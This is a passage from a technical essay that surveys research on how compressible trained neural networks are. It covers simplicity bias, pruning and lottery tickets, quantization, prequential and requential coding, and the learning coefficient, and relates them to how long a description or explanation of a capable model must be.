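Many researchers have taken these theorems to mean that each kind of problem needs a specially designed learner. If so, a broadly capable system would need many built-in assumptions, which would support premise 1. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the theorems average over the wrong problems. Almost all possible datasets are incompressible, and no learner can do well on those, but real datasets are compressible.

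They tested this by using trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets. The compressed file had to include the network, the code to run it, and the information needed to correct its predictions. For most of the tables they tested, and for the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this file was much smaller than the labels stored directly, which would almost never happen with random labels.

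In another experiment, they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained small image-recognition networks on the images. These networks are designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related, which was not true here, yet they predicted well. A bound similar to Wilson's, based on the networks' compressed size, accounted for most of their accuracy.

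Choosing a learner doesn't take much information either. Goldblum and colleagues cite a nearly state-of-the-art vision model whose code fits in 280 characters. Specifying one of 100 million candidate models takes only 27 bits, and they calculate that 20,000 held-out examples are enough to choose among them without serious overfitting.

Ebtekar and colleagues object that past success with simple explanations can't justify expecting more of it, because the counting argument applies equally to a series of problems. This is a serious problem for justifying induction, but it matters less for premise 1, which concerns how much information a predictor needs in the world as it is. The more relevant limitation, which also applies to Wilson's inequality, is that a dataset can be much more compressible than random data and still contain gigabytes of structure.

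### Simplicity bias in neural networks

A bias toward simplicity in the data helps a learner only if the learner has the same bias. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, looked for such a bias in networks small enough to study thoroughly. Each network had 10 layers of 40 neurons, with fewer than 20,000 weights in total, and computed a function of seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so a table of 128 bits specifies each function, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions. Mingard and colleagues measured a function's complexity, K, by how well a Lempel-Ziv method, which looks for repeated patterns, could compress its table.

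Researchers set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of getting a particular function with complexity K fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so the two effects cancelled, and the network was about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. If one picks functions at random instead of weights, nearly all of them have close to the maximum complexity.

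To test whether this bias made the networks generalise, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by increasing the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this no longer offset the far greater number of complex ones. They trained networks with the original and the weaker bias on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The networks with the weaker bias made many more errors when the target function was simple, and both kinds did poorly when it was complex. A learner that picked at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

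Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers with layers 200 neurons wide. Accuracy on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs dropped as the initial weights became more spread out. For the digits, they measured complexity by how densely a network's decision boundaries were packed around the images, and complexity rose with the spread of the initial weights.

Goldblum and colleagues studied much larger networks, versions of GPT-3 with up to 175 billion parameters, but they measured the simplicity of number sequences. Each sequence came from a formula built with addition, multiplication and integer division, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with its complexity, and the bias towards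 simple sequences was stronger in the largest version than in the smallest. Even GPT-2 models with random weights had a similar bias. When they generated 10-bit strings, those made by repeating a short block were exponentially more common than others, and training strengthened the effect.

Both studies are good evidence that networks are biased towards simple functions, but weaker evidence about how complex a capable network is. Even the most complex function in the seven-input experiments fits in 16 bytes, and we can infer little about the complexity of GPT-3's 175 billion weights from its bias towards short formulas. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases, which the training process introduces.

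The meaning of "simple" also depends on the description language, and with such short strings the choice of language can change the ranking. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any preference can be described as a preference for simplicity in some language. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other complexity measures, so the results are unlikely to be an artifact of the Lempel-Ziv method. For larger networks, researchers often use substitutes that they can calculate. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026), for example, uses the degree of a polynomial that approximates the network. But low-degree polynomials fit a step function badly, even though it is easy to describe.

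*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves that for looped transformers, which apply the same block repeatedly, the smallest total weight size needed to compute a function grows in proportion to K / log₂ K, where K is now the function's Kolmogorov complexity. Training usually includes weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, so a training run that found the best possible trade-off between fit and weight size would come close to the best possible compression. The proof doesn't show that training finds this optimum, and most current language models are not looped. Musat also found that randomly chosen weights probably don't favour short programs in looped transformers, unlike in the ordinary networks that Mingard and colleagues studied.

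A preference for simple functions can also lead a network to the wrong answer. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that problems that took evolution millions of years to solve are unlikely to have trivial solutions, so a very simple solution probably relies on a superficial cue. If that is right, the networks that do best on hard problems will learn more complex functions than the simplest one that fits the data.

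More training data can push networks toward more complex solutions. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* models a network as following the minimum description length (MDL) principle, so a more complex solution becomes the better choice once there are enough examples that it shortens the encoding of the data by more than the extra bits needed to describe the solution.

In the experiment, networks had to sort handwritten digits into those below and above 5. Colour was an easy but unreliable cue. Small watermarks were reliable during training, but using them required memorising many patterns. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to the shape of the digit or, in a separate test, from shape to the watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. A bias of this kind delays complexity but doesn't limit how much a model can eventually learn,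 and a language model trained on trillions of tokens has enough data to justify a great deal of complexity.

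## Pruning and lottery tickets

Researchers can't prove that a particular large network lacks a short description, but they can look for one. The most direct way is pruning, which means deleting weights, neurons or layers while trying to preserve performance. If the smaller network performs about as well as the original, its size gives a new upper bound on K_ε, the length of the shortest program with nearly the same loss.

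### Magnitude pruning

Magnitude pruning sets the weights with the smallest absolute values in a trained network to zero. A weight close to zero usually adds little to the sum it feeds into, but it can matter if its input is large. A newer method called Wanda therefore ranks weights by their absolute value multiplied by the typical size of their input. Accuracy usually drops straight after pruning, and researchers then train the remaining weights further to recover it. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, note that earlier researchers had removed more than 90% of some networks' weights without harming accuracy.

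The saving in bits is smaller than the saving in weights, because a pruned network needs a record of which weights survive. If a network has N weights of 16 bits each and pruning removes a fraction s of them, the total is

N × [16(1 − s) + H(s)] bits,

where H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s) is the average cost per weight of recording whether it survives. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the figures in gigabits are:

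| Weights removed | Surviving values | Record of which survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 0 | 112 |
| 50% | 56 | 7 | 63 |
| 90% | 11.2 | 3.3 | 14.5 |

Removing half the weights therefore shortens the description by only 44%. When 90% are removed, the remaining weights are rare enough that a good code can record their positions with less than half a bit per original weight. The total drops to about an eighth of the original size, which is still 1.8 gigabytes.

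### The lottery ticket hypothesis

If a small network can do the job, it seems wasteful to train a large one. But when researchers took the sparse pattern of connections left by pruning and trained it from new random weights, it usually reached a lower accuracy. Frankle and Carbin suspected that the starting values mattered, and tested this with a procedure called iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Set the network's weights at random and save a copy.
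2. Train the network.
3. Delete the smallest 20% or so of the remaining weights.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Return to step 2 with the smaller network.

Ten rounds of pruning leave about 11% of the weights, and fifteen leave 3.5%. Frankle and Carbin called the remaining subnetwork a winning ticket if, when trained alone, it matched the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that every large, randomly initialised network contains such a subnetwork.

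Frankle and Carbin's smallest network, Lenet, had 266,000 weights and classified handwritten digits. With 21% of its weights left, it reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. Its accuracy peaked with 13.5% left, at more than 0.3 percentage points above the original. It fell back to the original level with 3.6% left, which is fewer than 10,000 weights. As a control, they kept the surviving connections but gave them new random starting values. Accuracy then dropped below the original when 21% of the weights remained, compared with 2.9% for the tickets, which kept their original starting values.

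Three networks with 1.7 to 4.3 million weights, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, stayed above their original accuracy until only about 2% of their weights were left. The procedure was less reliable on larger networks. On VGG-19, which has 20 million weights, its results at the usual learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) were no better than those from new random starting values. Frankle and Carbin had to raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training to find tickets, some with as few as 1.5% of the weights. For a small residual network, even this gradual increase didn't work at the usual learning rate.

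In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) had the same trouble with ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier. When they reset the pruned network to its starting values, it was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the full network and hardly better than a subnetwork chosen at random. They solved this by resetting the surviving weights to their values from slightly later in training, a method called rewinding. ResNet-50 needed the values from 5.5% of the way through training, and the smaller ResNet-20 needed those from 0.8%.

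To explain this, they trained two copies of a network from the same point, showing them the data in different random orders. They then blended the two sets of weights in various proportions. They called the network stable if the blends made no more errors than the two copies. At the highest sparsities, the pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only if they were stable. The smallest digit classifier was stable from the start, while the larger networks became stable only after some training.

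A ticket may not mean that a small network could have learned the task by itself. In *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, Maene, Li and Moens (2021) used a more stable training method that let them reset even large networks to their original random weights, but the tickets then trained back to much the same region of solutions that the full network had found. They concluded that iterative pruning could not have found these tickets without training the full network first. The choice of which connections to keep therefore contains information that the full network learned from the data.

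Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) write in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that lottery tickets have not become a practical way to train networks. They quote Frankle himself as saying in 2023 that he no longer thought people should work on them. The lasting result for the complexity argument is that networks trained on small image datasets can do without most of their weights, and that the extra weights mainly help with training.

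### Good subnetworks in random networks

Choosing which connections to keep can even replace training the weights. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, gave every weight a random value and never changed it. They trained a separate score for each weight, and the network used only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. In a Wide ResNet-50 with 69 million random weights, they found a subnetwork of 20.6 million that classified 73.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly. A trained ResNet-34, with 21.8 million weights, has the same accuracy. The Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1% when trained normally.

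Ramanujan and colleagues explain informally why such subnetworks exist. Let q be the tiny probability that a given subnetwork is close to a good trained network, and let S be the number of subnetworks. The chance that none is close is about (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as the network gets wider because S grows quickly. This treats overlapping subnetworks as independent, so it isn't a proof. Malach and colleagues published a proof in 2020, which Jeffares and van der Schaar cite as theoretical support for the lottery ticket hypothesis.

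Pruning a random network stores information in the choice of which weights to keep instead of in their values. Suppose we want a weight between −1 and 1, and a random network has 1,000 candidates spread over that range. The closest one will typically be within about 0.001 of the target. But it takes about 10 bits to specify which candidate to keep, and that is also enough to write down the weight itself to the same precision.

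A seed reproduces the ImageNet subnetwork's random weights, so only the choice of which weights to keep has to be stored. Recording which 30% of the 69 million weights to keep takes about 0.88 bits per weight, or 61 million bits in all. The weights of the trained ResNet-34, which has the same accuracy, take 349 million bits at 16 bits each. The subnetwork's description is therefore nearly six times shorter, but it is a list of choices among random numbers, which is no easier to read than the trained weights.

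The method also works for text. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) reused a single layer of random weights at every depth of a translation model, selecting a different subset of its weights each time. With word representations taken from a trained model, the subnetworks reached 98% and 92% of the scores of trained transformers on two benchmarks.

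### Pruning language models in 2026

Language models tolerate much less pruning than small image classifiers. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, pruned reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, without retraining them. They then tested one 7-billion-parameter model on the difficult mathematics problems it had solved before pruning. It still solved 92% of them with half its weights removed, and 78% with 60% removed.

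Most of the additional errors at 60% were failures to finish. The share of responses that reached the length limit without a final answer rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share of wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. Many unfinished responses repeated themselves. In 41% of them, the correct answer had already appeared, typically about an eighth of the way through. Allowing four times as much text fixed almost none of them.

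Nguyen and colleagues also fed the pruned models the original model's reasoning and measured the probability they gave the stop marker at the right place. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this probability was above 90% at 60% sparsity but only about 4% at 70%. Adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, without changing its weights, made it stop more often and raised its accuracy.

Some of the drop in scores therefore reflects an easily corrected fault, so a benchmark score can overstate how much a pruned model has lost. But more than half of the unfinished responses did not contain the correct answer. When the pruned model did finish, it got 94% of the problems right, though those problems may have been easier.

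Whole layers are much harder to remove than scattered weights. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on answers written by the original models. One version of Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks where it had to write out a solution.

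Further training on school mathematics problems did not close the gap:

| Model | Original | After pruning | Best after training on similar problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | not given | 11.3% |

Long answers give a model many chances to go wrong, so Shrestha and colleagues also tested models on arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, for which the model had to produce only a single digit. Removing just one layer near the middle of Llama greatly reduced its accuracy. When they removed a quarter of the layers, the average accuracy of three models fell to 29%, and fine-tuning recovered only part of the loss. In one written solution, a pruned model planned the steps correctly but calculated 32 × 6 as 364. Pruned models also mismatched brackets in computer code, for example closing a square bracket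 with a round one.

Much longer retraining may not be enough either. Shrestha and colleagues tested Minitron, a public model made by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and training the rest to imitate the original on about 94 billion tokens. After this retraining, Minitron got 13% of simple sums right, compared with 58% for the original. Even with more fine-tuning, it scored only about half as high as the original on school mathematics and a third as high on a programming test, and it still wrote code with invalid syntax. Minitron's developers reported better results after additional training on mathematics, code and instructions, and Shrestha and colleagues don't claim that recovery is impossible.

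A likely explanation is that some calculations need several steps in sequence. Deleting scattered weights makes each step less accurate, while deleting a layer removes a step. Choosing among given answers may not need all the steps, which would explain why multiple-choice scores fall less. If so, the results of deleting layers show that these models need a certain depth of computation, which is different from needing a certain number of bits.

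Mixture-of-experts models can lose far more of their parameters, at least for a narrow purpose. In these models, each MLP layer consists of many alternative networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few for each token. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (Zhang, Lange and colleagues, 2026) removed 70% of the experts from a Qwen model, reducing it from 35 billion parameters to about 12.5 billion. After fine-tuning, its accuracy at controlling household devices fell by a statistically insignificant 0.37%. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, mostly lost less than 0.6% in accuracy when pruned by 10%, but their accuracy fell sharply under heavier pruning.

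Part of the difference is that the pruned mixture-of-experts model still used eight experts and about 3 billion parameters per token, so each token received as much computation as before. But turning off a light requires little of a general model's knowledge, so pruning could remove experts that help with medieval history or organic chemistry without affecting the test. The result therefore doesn't show that 70% of the model was redundant.

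Under heavy pruning, the dense models more often chose the wrong device or setting than the wrong kind of action. One model with half its parameters removed refused 81% of valid commands, compared with 8% before pruning. It also correctly refused 99.9% of impossible commands, so a test made up only of those would have made it look excellent.

The results for scattered weights suggest that a dense language model can lose about half its weights before its reasoning clearly gets worse. For the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier table, that leaves 63 gigabits, or about 8 gigabytes. This fits Wilson's remark that many language models are not overparametrised. It also gives premise 2 some support, but only a limited amount, because pruning can only find descriptions that are smaller versions of the same network. For example, AlphaZero's training program is a much shorter description of its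 weights, and pruning would not find it.

### Redundancy in a fine-tuning update

Fine-tuning can look as if it shows much greater redundancy. Researchers often measure this with intrinsic dimension. Let θ₀ be the weights of a model before fine-tuning, and restrict training to

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where z is a short list of d adjustable numbers and P is a fixed random matrix that spreads them over all the weights. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that gives nearly the same performance as adjusting every weight freely. It measures the size of the change needed to get from θ₀ to a good solution, and θ₀ itself comes free.

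A simpler restriction is to pick a few weights at random and train only those. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the better ones more likely. They used Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems and a sorting task. They tried 20 random selections of 1% of the weights, and training only the selected weights nearly always worked at least as well as training every weight. Any two selections had almost no weights in common. Performance held up down to roughly 0.05% of the weights and collapsed at around 0.01%.

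In the smaller model, 0.05% is about 247,000 weights. At 16 bits each, the update takes half a megabyte, compared with almost a gigabyte for the model. Recording which weights were updated adds almost nothing to that size, because they were chosen at random and a seed can reproduce the choice. In pruning, the choice of weights has to be stored.

Adewuyi and colleagues explain the result by noting that each training step can change the model's behaviour only slightly. If only a few directions in weight space have much effect on behaviour, almost any large enough random set of weights can produce a change along them. On the sorting task they estimated about 44 such directions. But training failed even with about 49,000 adjustable weights, so the estimate doesn't explain where the limit lies. The direction of useful change may also vary from step to step, in which case the whole update would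 involve more than 44 directions. Another reason to expect small updates is that marking an answer right or wrong supplies at most one bit of information.

These experiments provide little evidence about how complex a capable model must be. The half-megabyte update works only in combination with the gigabyte of weights that training left unchanged. Chen and colleagues, whom Adewuyi and colleagues cite, found that random selections of weights failed on vision tasks, where they had to use careful pruning instead. A small update could still help someone understand what fine-tuning changed, although its effects would depend on the rest of the model.

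### Whether pruned networks are easier to interpret

Pruning could make a network easier to understand, because unnecessary weights might hide a simple mechanism, or harder, because a smaller network might have to pack its concepts together more tightly. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) tested both possibilities on ResNet-50 using network dissection, which compares the parts of an image that activate a unit with the parts that people have labelled as, say, a dog, a bed or a striped texture. A unit counts as interpretable if the two areas overlap enough.

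Pruning did not change the number of interpretable units until fewer than about 17% of the weights remained, which was also when accuracy began to fall. With 11% of the weights left, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those responded to the same concept as before. The weights that were unnecessary for accuracy had not helped the units represent concepts or made those concepts harder to find.

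Frankle and Bau examined units one at a time, so pruning could still have simplified how units work together. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested this possibility in vision transformers. For each of 100 kinds of object, Zhang searched for a circuit, a small set of internal components that could reproduce the model's decisions about that object while every other component was held at its average value. In the unpruned model, a circuit contained 15.0% of the components on average, or about 11,000. In models pruned to 70% or 90% sparsity and retrained, the circuits contained between 15.6% and 15.9%.

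Circuits in the pruned models had three to nine times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the models. A person reading a circuit would have as many parts to explain, with fewer connections between them. The weights also formed more clearly separated clusters, yet circuits for different objects shared at least as many components as they had before pruning.

Zhang also checked that the circuits mattered to the model's decisions. Pruning 70% of the weights without retraining cut the model's accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring the deleted weights inside the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Across all 100 objects, restoring the weights in an object's own circuit reversed 93% of the damage, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%. Zhang suggests that pruning comes too late to simplify a computation that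 the full network has already organised. Zhang contrasts this with language models trained with sparse weights from the start, which do have smaller circuits.

A toy study suggests why the surviving weights are so hard to read. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, trained networks, most with 16 or 32 hidden neurons, to evaluate logical formulas such as "(a and b and c and d) or (e and f and g and h)". An earlier layer, C₀, first mixes the variables together, so the hidden layer's weights, W₁, look like noise. But Bebchuk and Shavit know C₀ and can calculate

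C₁ = W₁C₀,

a table of how strongly each neuron responds to each original variable. After training, the table has clear patterns. A neuron that counts as evidence for the formula being true has, for example, positive entries for a, b, c and d together.

Each entry in C₁ is a sum over many weights, so deleting some of the weights in W₁ changes the whole table. In one run, the full network was 97.8% accurate. Keeping only the largest quarter of the trained weights in W₁ reduced accuracy to 72.5%. Resetting those weights to their random starting values raised it to 85.6% before retraining, because deleting the other weights had already brought many of the useful patterns into C₁. Retraining raised accuracy to 96.3%, but the patterns were often on different neurons than in the full network.

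Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a winning ticket preserves a set of starting points close to the useful patterns, not particular weights or neurons. They stress that this may not extend to larger networks. In their example, W₁ looks like noise before and after pruning, and the mechanism becomes readable only after multiplying by C₀. Nobody has an equivalent of C₀ for an ordinary network, and pruning doesn't provide one.

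## How many bits a trained network holds

Pruning shortens a network's description by deleting weights, but each remaining weight still takes 16 bits, many of which may matter no more than the deleted weights did. Quantization saves bits by storing each weight less precisely. Prequential and requential coding instead give a receiver what it needs to train the same network again, without listing the weights.

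### Quantization

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest value on a coarse grid. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use a simple version with a limit m and an even number n_q. They move any weight outside the range from −m to m to the nearer end, then round every weight to the nearest of n_q − 1 evenly spaced values from −m to m. Each weight then takes log₂ n_q bits. With m = 1 and n_q = 16, the values are 1/7 apart, so a weight of 0.40 becomes 3/7 (about 0.43) and takes 4 bits.

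More careful compression methods account for how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights. According to *Requential Coding*, by Qiu and colleagues, the best ones store language models in 4 bits per weight or fewer with little loss of performance. At 4 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters takes 28 gigabits. Removing half its weights and keeping the rest at 16 bits would take 63 gigabits, including one bit per original weight to record which were kept.

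The size of a quantized file depends on the number of weights and hardly at all on what the network has learned. Suppose a billion-parameter network is trained on ten sentences, starting from random weights. The training program, the random seed and the ten sentences would be enough to recreate the trained network, and together they would take up a few kilobytes. A quantized file of the same network would take up at least 125 megabytes, because quantization can't go below 1 bit per weight.

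### Sending the training data

In that example, the short description is the data plus a program for learning from it. Prequential coding turns this into a general method. The statistician Philip Dawid described it in 1984, and Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier applied it to deep networks in 2018.

The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same training program. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the network's own predictions, so likelier data take fewer bits. The receiver decodes the batch, both sides train on it, and their networks are identical again. They repeat this with the next batch, which usually takes fewer bits because the predictions have improved. If Pₜ is the network before batch Xₜ, the total length is

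L = Σ log₂ 1/Pₜ(Xₜ),

which is the area under the training loss curve. At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network.

The number of parameters doesn't appear in this formula, but the amount of data matters a great deal. If the data come from a distribution P*, a batch costs on average

H(Xₜ) + KL(P* ‖ Pₜ) bits.

H is the entropy, the part that no predictor could remove. KL(Q ‖ P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode samples from Q with a code designed for P. The divergence shrinks as the network improves, but the entropy appears again in every batch, even after the network has nothing left to learn.

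Qiu and colleagues trained transformers with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens of text or images, and the prequential codes were longer than the weights stored at 32 bits each. For example, if text takes an average of 5 bits per token, 2 billion tokens take 10 billion bits, while the weights take 3.2 billion. To estimate how many bits the network alone contains, researchers often take the length of the prequential code and subtract the number of bits the data would need under the final network. The result is only an estimate, because the difference between two code lengths isn't a code that anyone could decode.

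### Requential coding

Most of the bits in a prequential code encode the exact training data. These bits are largely wasted, because a network trained on a different random sample from the same source would be about as good. Requential coding avoids them by using two networks. A teacher trains on real data, while a student, the network the code describes, trains only on samples it generated itself.

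The sender has both networks, and the receiver has only the student. They agree beforehand on the student's starting weights, the training program, the batch size, the number of steps and a random seed. At each step:

1. The student generates a long sequence of candidate batches, using random numbers derived from the seed.
2. The sender compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to each candidate, and accepts one. The rule for accepting makes the chosen batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
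3. The sender transmits the position of that candidate in the sequence.
4. The receiver regenerates the candidate from the seed and its position.
5. Both sides train the student on it, and the sender trains the teacher on more real data.

The list of positions and the agreed settings completely describe the final student. The receiver never sees the teacher or the real data.

If the teacher assigns the accepted batch x 1,000 times the probability that the student does, batches like x are 1,000 times rarer in the student's output than in the teacher's, so the sender has to look through roughly 1,000 candidates to find one. Writing down its position in the list takes about log₂ 1,000, or 10, bits. In general, the position takes about log₂ (Qₜ(x)/Pₜ(x)) bits, where Qₜ is the teacher. The average of this quantity over the teacher's distribution is, by definition, KL(Qₜ ‖ Pₜ), so the whole code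 is about as long as the sum of the divergences between teacher and student over all the steps. The proven bound adds 2 log₂(1 + KL) and a little over 5 bits per step, which hardly matters when a batch contains hundreds of thousands of tokens.

For example, suppose the teacher gives a coin a 90% chance of heads and the student gives it 50%. Prequential coding, which sends the particular tosses using the student's predictions, takes 1,000 bits for 1,000 tosses, of which 469 are entropy. The requential message takes only the other 531 or so, which are the divergence between teacher and student. Once the student has also learned to give heads 90%, prequential coding still takes 469 bits for every 1,000 tosses, whereas the requential sender can accept the first candidate.

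The teacher should therefore stay close to the student but remain slightly better. Qiu and colleagues gave both networks the same architecture and starting weights. In their language models, the divergence was about equal to the gap between the two networks' losses on real data, so the code length was roughly the area between their loss curves. They shortened the code further by averaging the teacher's weights over recent steps, which smooths out random fluctuations that the student would otherwise copy. They also paused the student from time to time, reset the teacher to a copy of it, and trained the teacher until it regained its earlier loss. The new teacher was as good as the old one but usually closer to the student, and the pause added no bits to the code.

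Sending a network in this way is impractical. At 1 bit per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens, in batches of about half a million, needs about 26,000 bits per batch, so the sender would have to search about 2^26,000 candidates for each batch. Smaller batches make the search easier but the code longer. Qiu and colleagues prove that the short code exists and calculate its length without running the search, by drawing batches directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences. This takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. For one model of this size, they estimate that the length of an actual code would almost certainly be within 1% of the calculated length.

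### About one bit per parameter

For compute-optimal language models, the requential code uses about 1 bit per parameter. A compute-optimal model has the balance of size and training data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Qiu and colleagues take this balance to be 20 tokens per parameter. At 1 bit per parameter, a billion-parameter model takes up 125 megabytes, compared with 500 megabytes after 4-bit quantization and 2 gigabytes at 16 bits.

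That is a large saving, but 125 megabytes is still too much to study line by line in practice. Printed as code with 40 characters to a line, it would run to about 3 million lines. Someone who studied one line a minute for eight hours a day would need about 18 years to finish.

As the models grew, bits per parameter fell roughly as a power law, but more slowly than the number of parameters rose, so larger compute-optimal models still had longer codes in total. The largest model had a billion parameters, so any figure for today's biggest models is an extrapolation. At 1 bit per parameter, the 807-gigabyte Qwen model would shrink to about 50 gigabytes. The power law suggests less than 1 bit per parameter, but developers train many released models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which should raise the number of bits.

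These lengths are upper limits. The code gets longer at every training step, even if the student later forgets some of what it learned, and a better choice of teachers would shorten it. The code also describes only the student, so applying the method to an existing model would require training a student to imitate that model. The code's length would then be an upper limit on K_ε, the length of the shortest program with nearly the same loss.

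### Larger models with shorter codes

Qiu and colleagues also compared models of different sizes at the same loss. In each comparison, they recorded how many bits the larger models had accumulated when they reached the smallest model's final loss. The larger models had shorter codes, even as the parameter count rose by two orders of magnitude. Their codes were well below 1 bit per parameter, which no method that stores every weight separately can achieve.

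Larger models learn more from each example, so they reach a given loss in fewer steps and with fewer choices by the sender. Ensembles had a similar advantage. Up to eight networks with 77 million parameters each trained on the same stream of samples, and their averaged predictions served as the student. Larger ensembles needed fewer bits to match the final loss of a single network.

Part of the advantage comes from extra computation, because a larger model takes more work to decode. Qiu and colleagues think smaller models might compress further if a larger model helped to encode their training data. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that the larger models compute simpler functions. But it shows that a model with more parameters can have a shorter description, so ranking models' complexity by parameter count can give the wrong order.

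A shorter code also gives a stronger guarantee that a model will do well on new data. Wilson's inequality assumes independent examples, which the successive tokens of a text are not. A version for language models allows for this. If L is the code length in bits, D is the number of training tokens and V is the size of the vocabulary, then, leaving out a small term for the confidence level,

C = L ln 2 / D,

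true loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C.

The losses are in nats, and Σ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token. The guarantee applies to a slightly smoothed version of the model's predictions. At 1 bit per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, C is about 0.035, and with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the terms without Σ add up to about 0.64 nats. At 4 bits per parameter, they add up to about 2 nats, which is a lot for a language model. On a dataset that treats each character as a token, Qiu and colleagues obtained a guaranteed gap of only 0.26 nats for a compute-optimal model with 247 million parameters.

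The bound also helps detect overfitting. When models trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, their training loss kept falling, but the code grew fast enough to outweigh the improvement, so the best guarantee came after about one pass through the data.

### Decoding means training again

A reader can learn nothing about how the network works from a requential code. Suppose the message at step 3,000 is the number 48,213. It identifies one of the batches that the student would generate at that step, so the same number would identify different text if any earlier message had been different. The receiver must repeat the previous 2,999 training steps to find out which batch the number refers to.

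Decoding the message takes about as much computation as an ordinary training run, and the receiver ends up with a network of a billion weights, which is what an interpretability researcher starts with. AlphaZero's training recipe has the same drawback, but a person can at least read the recipe. The list of positions looks like random numbers, as we would expect from Chaitin's argument about shortest descriptions.

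So the 125 megabytes is an estimate of how much information training put into the network, which bears on premise 2. It does not measure how long a readable explanation would be. The explanation could be much longer, because it would have to state many things that the decoder works out by training, or shorter, if it left out most of the facts the network had stored and covered only the behaviour someone cared about.

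### The learning coefficient

Both training codes depend on how a network was trained. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, instead starts from the final weights and measures how precisely they must be specified. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet explains that neural networks need their own theory because classical statistics assumes that different parameters give different models. In a neural network, one can always change the weights in some directions without changing what the network computes. Watanabe calls such models singular.

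Let w* be a network's trained weights, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. The larger this region, the less precisely one needs to specify the weights, and the number of bits required is about log₂ 1/V(ε) plus a constant. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1),

so the number of bits is about λ log₂(1/ε), with a smaller correction that depends on m. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient.

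For example, suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, measured from their trained values, and the loss rises by w₁² + w₂². The region where the loss rises by at most ε is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. Dividing the tolerance ε by four also divides the area by four, so specifying the weights takes 2 more bits. If w₂ has no effect and the loss rises by w₁², the region is a strip of width 2√ε. Then λ is 1/2, and the same change in tolerance adds only 1 bit. If the loss rises by w₁⁴, which is very flat near zero, λ is 1/4 and the same change adds half a bit.

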